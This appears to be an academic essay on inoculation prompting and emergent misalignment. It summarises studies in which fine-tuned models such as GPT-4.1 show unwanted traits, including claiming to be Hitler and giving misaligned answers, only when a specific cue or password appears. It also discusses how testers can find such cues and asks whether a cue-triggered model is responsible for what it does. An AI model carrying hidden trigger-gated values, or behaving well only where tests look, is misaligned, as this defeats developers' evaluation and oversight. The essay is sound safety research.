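Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model then said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the distinctive format of those 90 examples. Inoculation, which here meant adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, almost eliminated the claim in nine of ten runs when the test had no such prompt. With the prompt, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Telling them at test time never to adopt an unexpected character often had the same effect. So did telling them to be funny when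 roleplaying, although the rate for that prompt ranged from 0% to 90% between runs.

Similarly, after training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 became misaligned when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", though the original model did not. The control in which Betley's group presented insecure code as teaching material has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing a class. For GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%.

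Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning reduces errors on the training data both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to features of the context. The remedies mostly act on the general tendencies, but two changes to inoculation reduced the context-tied ones. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the inoculation prompt caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including the written reasoning behind the answers reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.

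Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, changed the prompts instead. They assumed that a developer could identify a few clean examples, about 5% of the data, that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training data and gave them varied ordinary prompts, while every other example kept the inoculation prompt. Across six combinations of model and traits, the unwanted trait appeared much less often under ordinary prompts, and the models kept more of the wanted trait than under standard inoculation. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait spread, while inoculating clean ones by mistake did little harm.

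The model still showed the trait when asked for it. When the researchers replaced half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the trait's strength under that prompt fell by about half.

### How a tester could find the cue

A tester who has the training data can write each test question twice, once normally and once with some feature of the data, such as its subject, its format or a phrase from its prompts. The original model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data should answer the same pairs, since a strange prompt may affect any model. Suppose the coaching company dilutes its flattering conversations with ordinary ones and then asks about school essays. With invented figures, the results might be:

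| Fails to mention a serious flaw | Released assistant | Copy trained on frank coaching | Copy trained on diluted praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| School essays, worded like a business pitch | 11% | 12% | 48% |

Without the second row, the company would conclude that the fine-tune had hardly spread. The shift from the released assistant is about 0.01 for ordinary essays and 0.42 for the reworded ones.

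The test should also include prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked the unwanted behaviour with an invented word and found that negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought the behaviour back. The tester should also look at each question separately. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the remaining misalignment came from only two of the eight questions.

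Comparing activations can help testers choose which prompts to try. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. They ranked many other prompts by how closely the activations just before the answer matched those from the inoculated training examples. This ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by similarity of meaning. For a model inoculated against capital letters, similarity of meaning was no use, while the activations gave a correlation of 0.90. The experiments covered two sizes of one model family. To compare activations, a tester would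 need the training data or the inoculation prompt.

Testing is much harder without the data, because the possible cues are endless. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor reads activations on neutral prompts, so it might well miss a change that appears only with a cue. More varied tests would help. MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

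### A character that waits for its cue

Suppose the psychologists leave Sally's kindness alone but arrange for Chuck's values to replace it whenever she hears a foghorn. She lives inland and is as kind as ever for a year. Then she visits the coast, hears a foghorn, and kills another guest at her hotel. When the sound stops, she is horrified by what she did.

While the horn sounds, her old values guide nothing she does, so it seems best to call the change global within one context, even though the manipulation changes very little of her conduct overall. The same would be true of a model that answers well until a question mentions the sea, if its old values stopped guiding it then. Averaging its conduct over all conversations would make the change look local only because most conversations don't mention the sea.

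Mele's condition excuses Sally only if she could refrain solely because of implanted values, or could not refrain at all in Luther's sense. Her kindness still exists and will return in an hour, but a value that cannot affect the decision does not help her refrain, any more than Nora's weakened honesty would. So if the horn silences her kindness completely, she meets this clause. If it only gives her a violent urge that her kindness can still oppose, she is closer to Carl.

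Another of Mele's clauses requires the transformation to be very recent, and the psychologists operated a year ago. But Sally had never experienced the new values before the first horn, so she has had no chance to make them her own. We should therefore date the transformation from the first horn, and the year of kindness shouldn't count against her. For a model, the months between a fine-tune and the first cue should matter just as little.

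The experiments don't settle which kind of case the models fall under. With the coding prompt, the GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code still gave acceptable answers more than three-quarters of the time. Perhaps its old values were still competing with the new tendency, or perhaps most of the questions didn't bring that tendency out. A developer could investigate by adding reasons for caution to the test for unsafe DIY advice while keeping the cue in the prompt.

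People also behave differently in different settings, and we don't usually treat that as an excuse. A barrister who is ruthless in court and gentle at home can explain why a trial calls for ruthlessness, and she can approve of it by her gentler values. But a fishing trip is no reason to give someone dangerous advice, and a prompt forbidding unexpected characters brought the character out even though it was a reason not to adopt one. A cue whose effect makes no sense as a response to reasons looks more like the psychologists' foghorn than like a courtroom.

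Frankfurt and Talbert could still hold the agent responsible while the cue lasts, whereas Matheson could point to its lack of a coherent psychology. The model keeps its knowledge and abilities when the cue appears, and it can continue the same conversation, so it is simpler to think of one agent whose values have changed than of a second agent, created by the fine-tune, that the cue brings out. Mele's condition would not apply to a second agent, because that agent would never have had any old values to lose.

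Developers can also deliberately confine a disposition to certain prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show the unwanted trait mainly when a prompt contained a password, and suggest that a company could delete the password from unauthorised users' requests. That makes accidents less likely, but it gives whoever holds the password control over which values the model acts on. On Waller's view, the model would deserve less blame for harm the holder caused by using the password.

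The agent may also know something about its own cue. Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models with hidden triggers tend to agree that their behaviour depends unusually on some feature of the user's message. If Sally knew about the foghorn and went to the coast without warning anyone, she might be to blame for the killing even if she could not have stopped herself at the time, much like the drunk driver.
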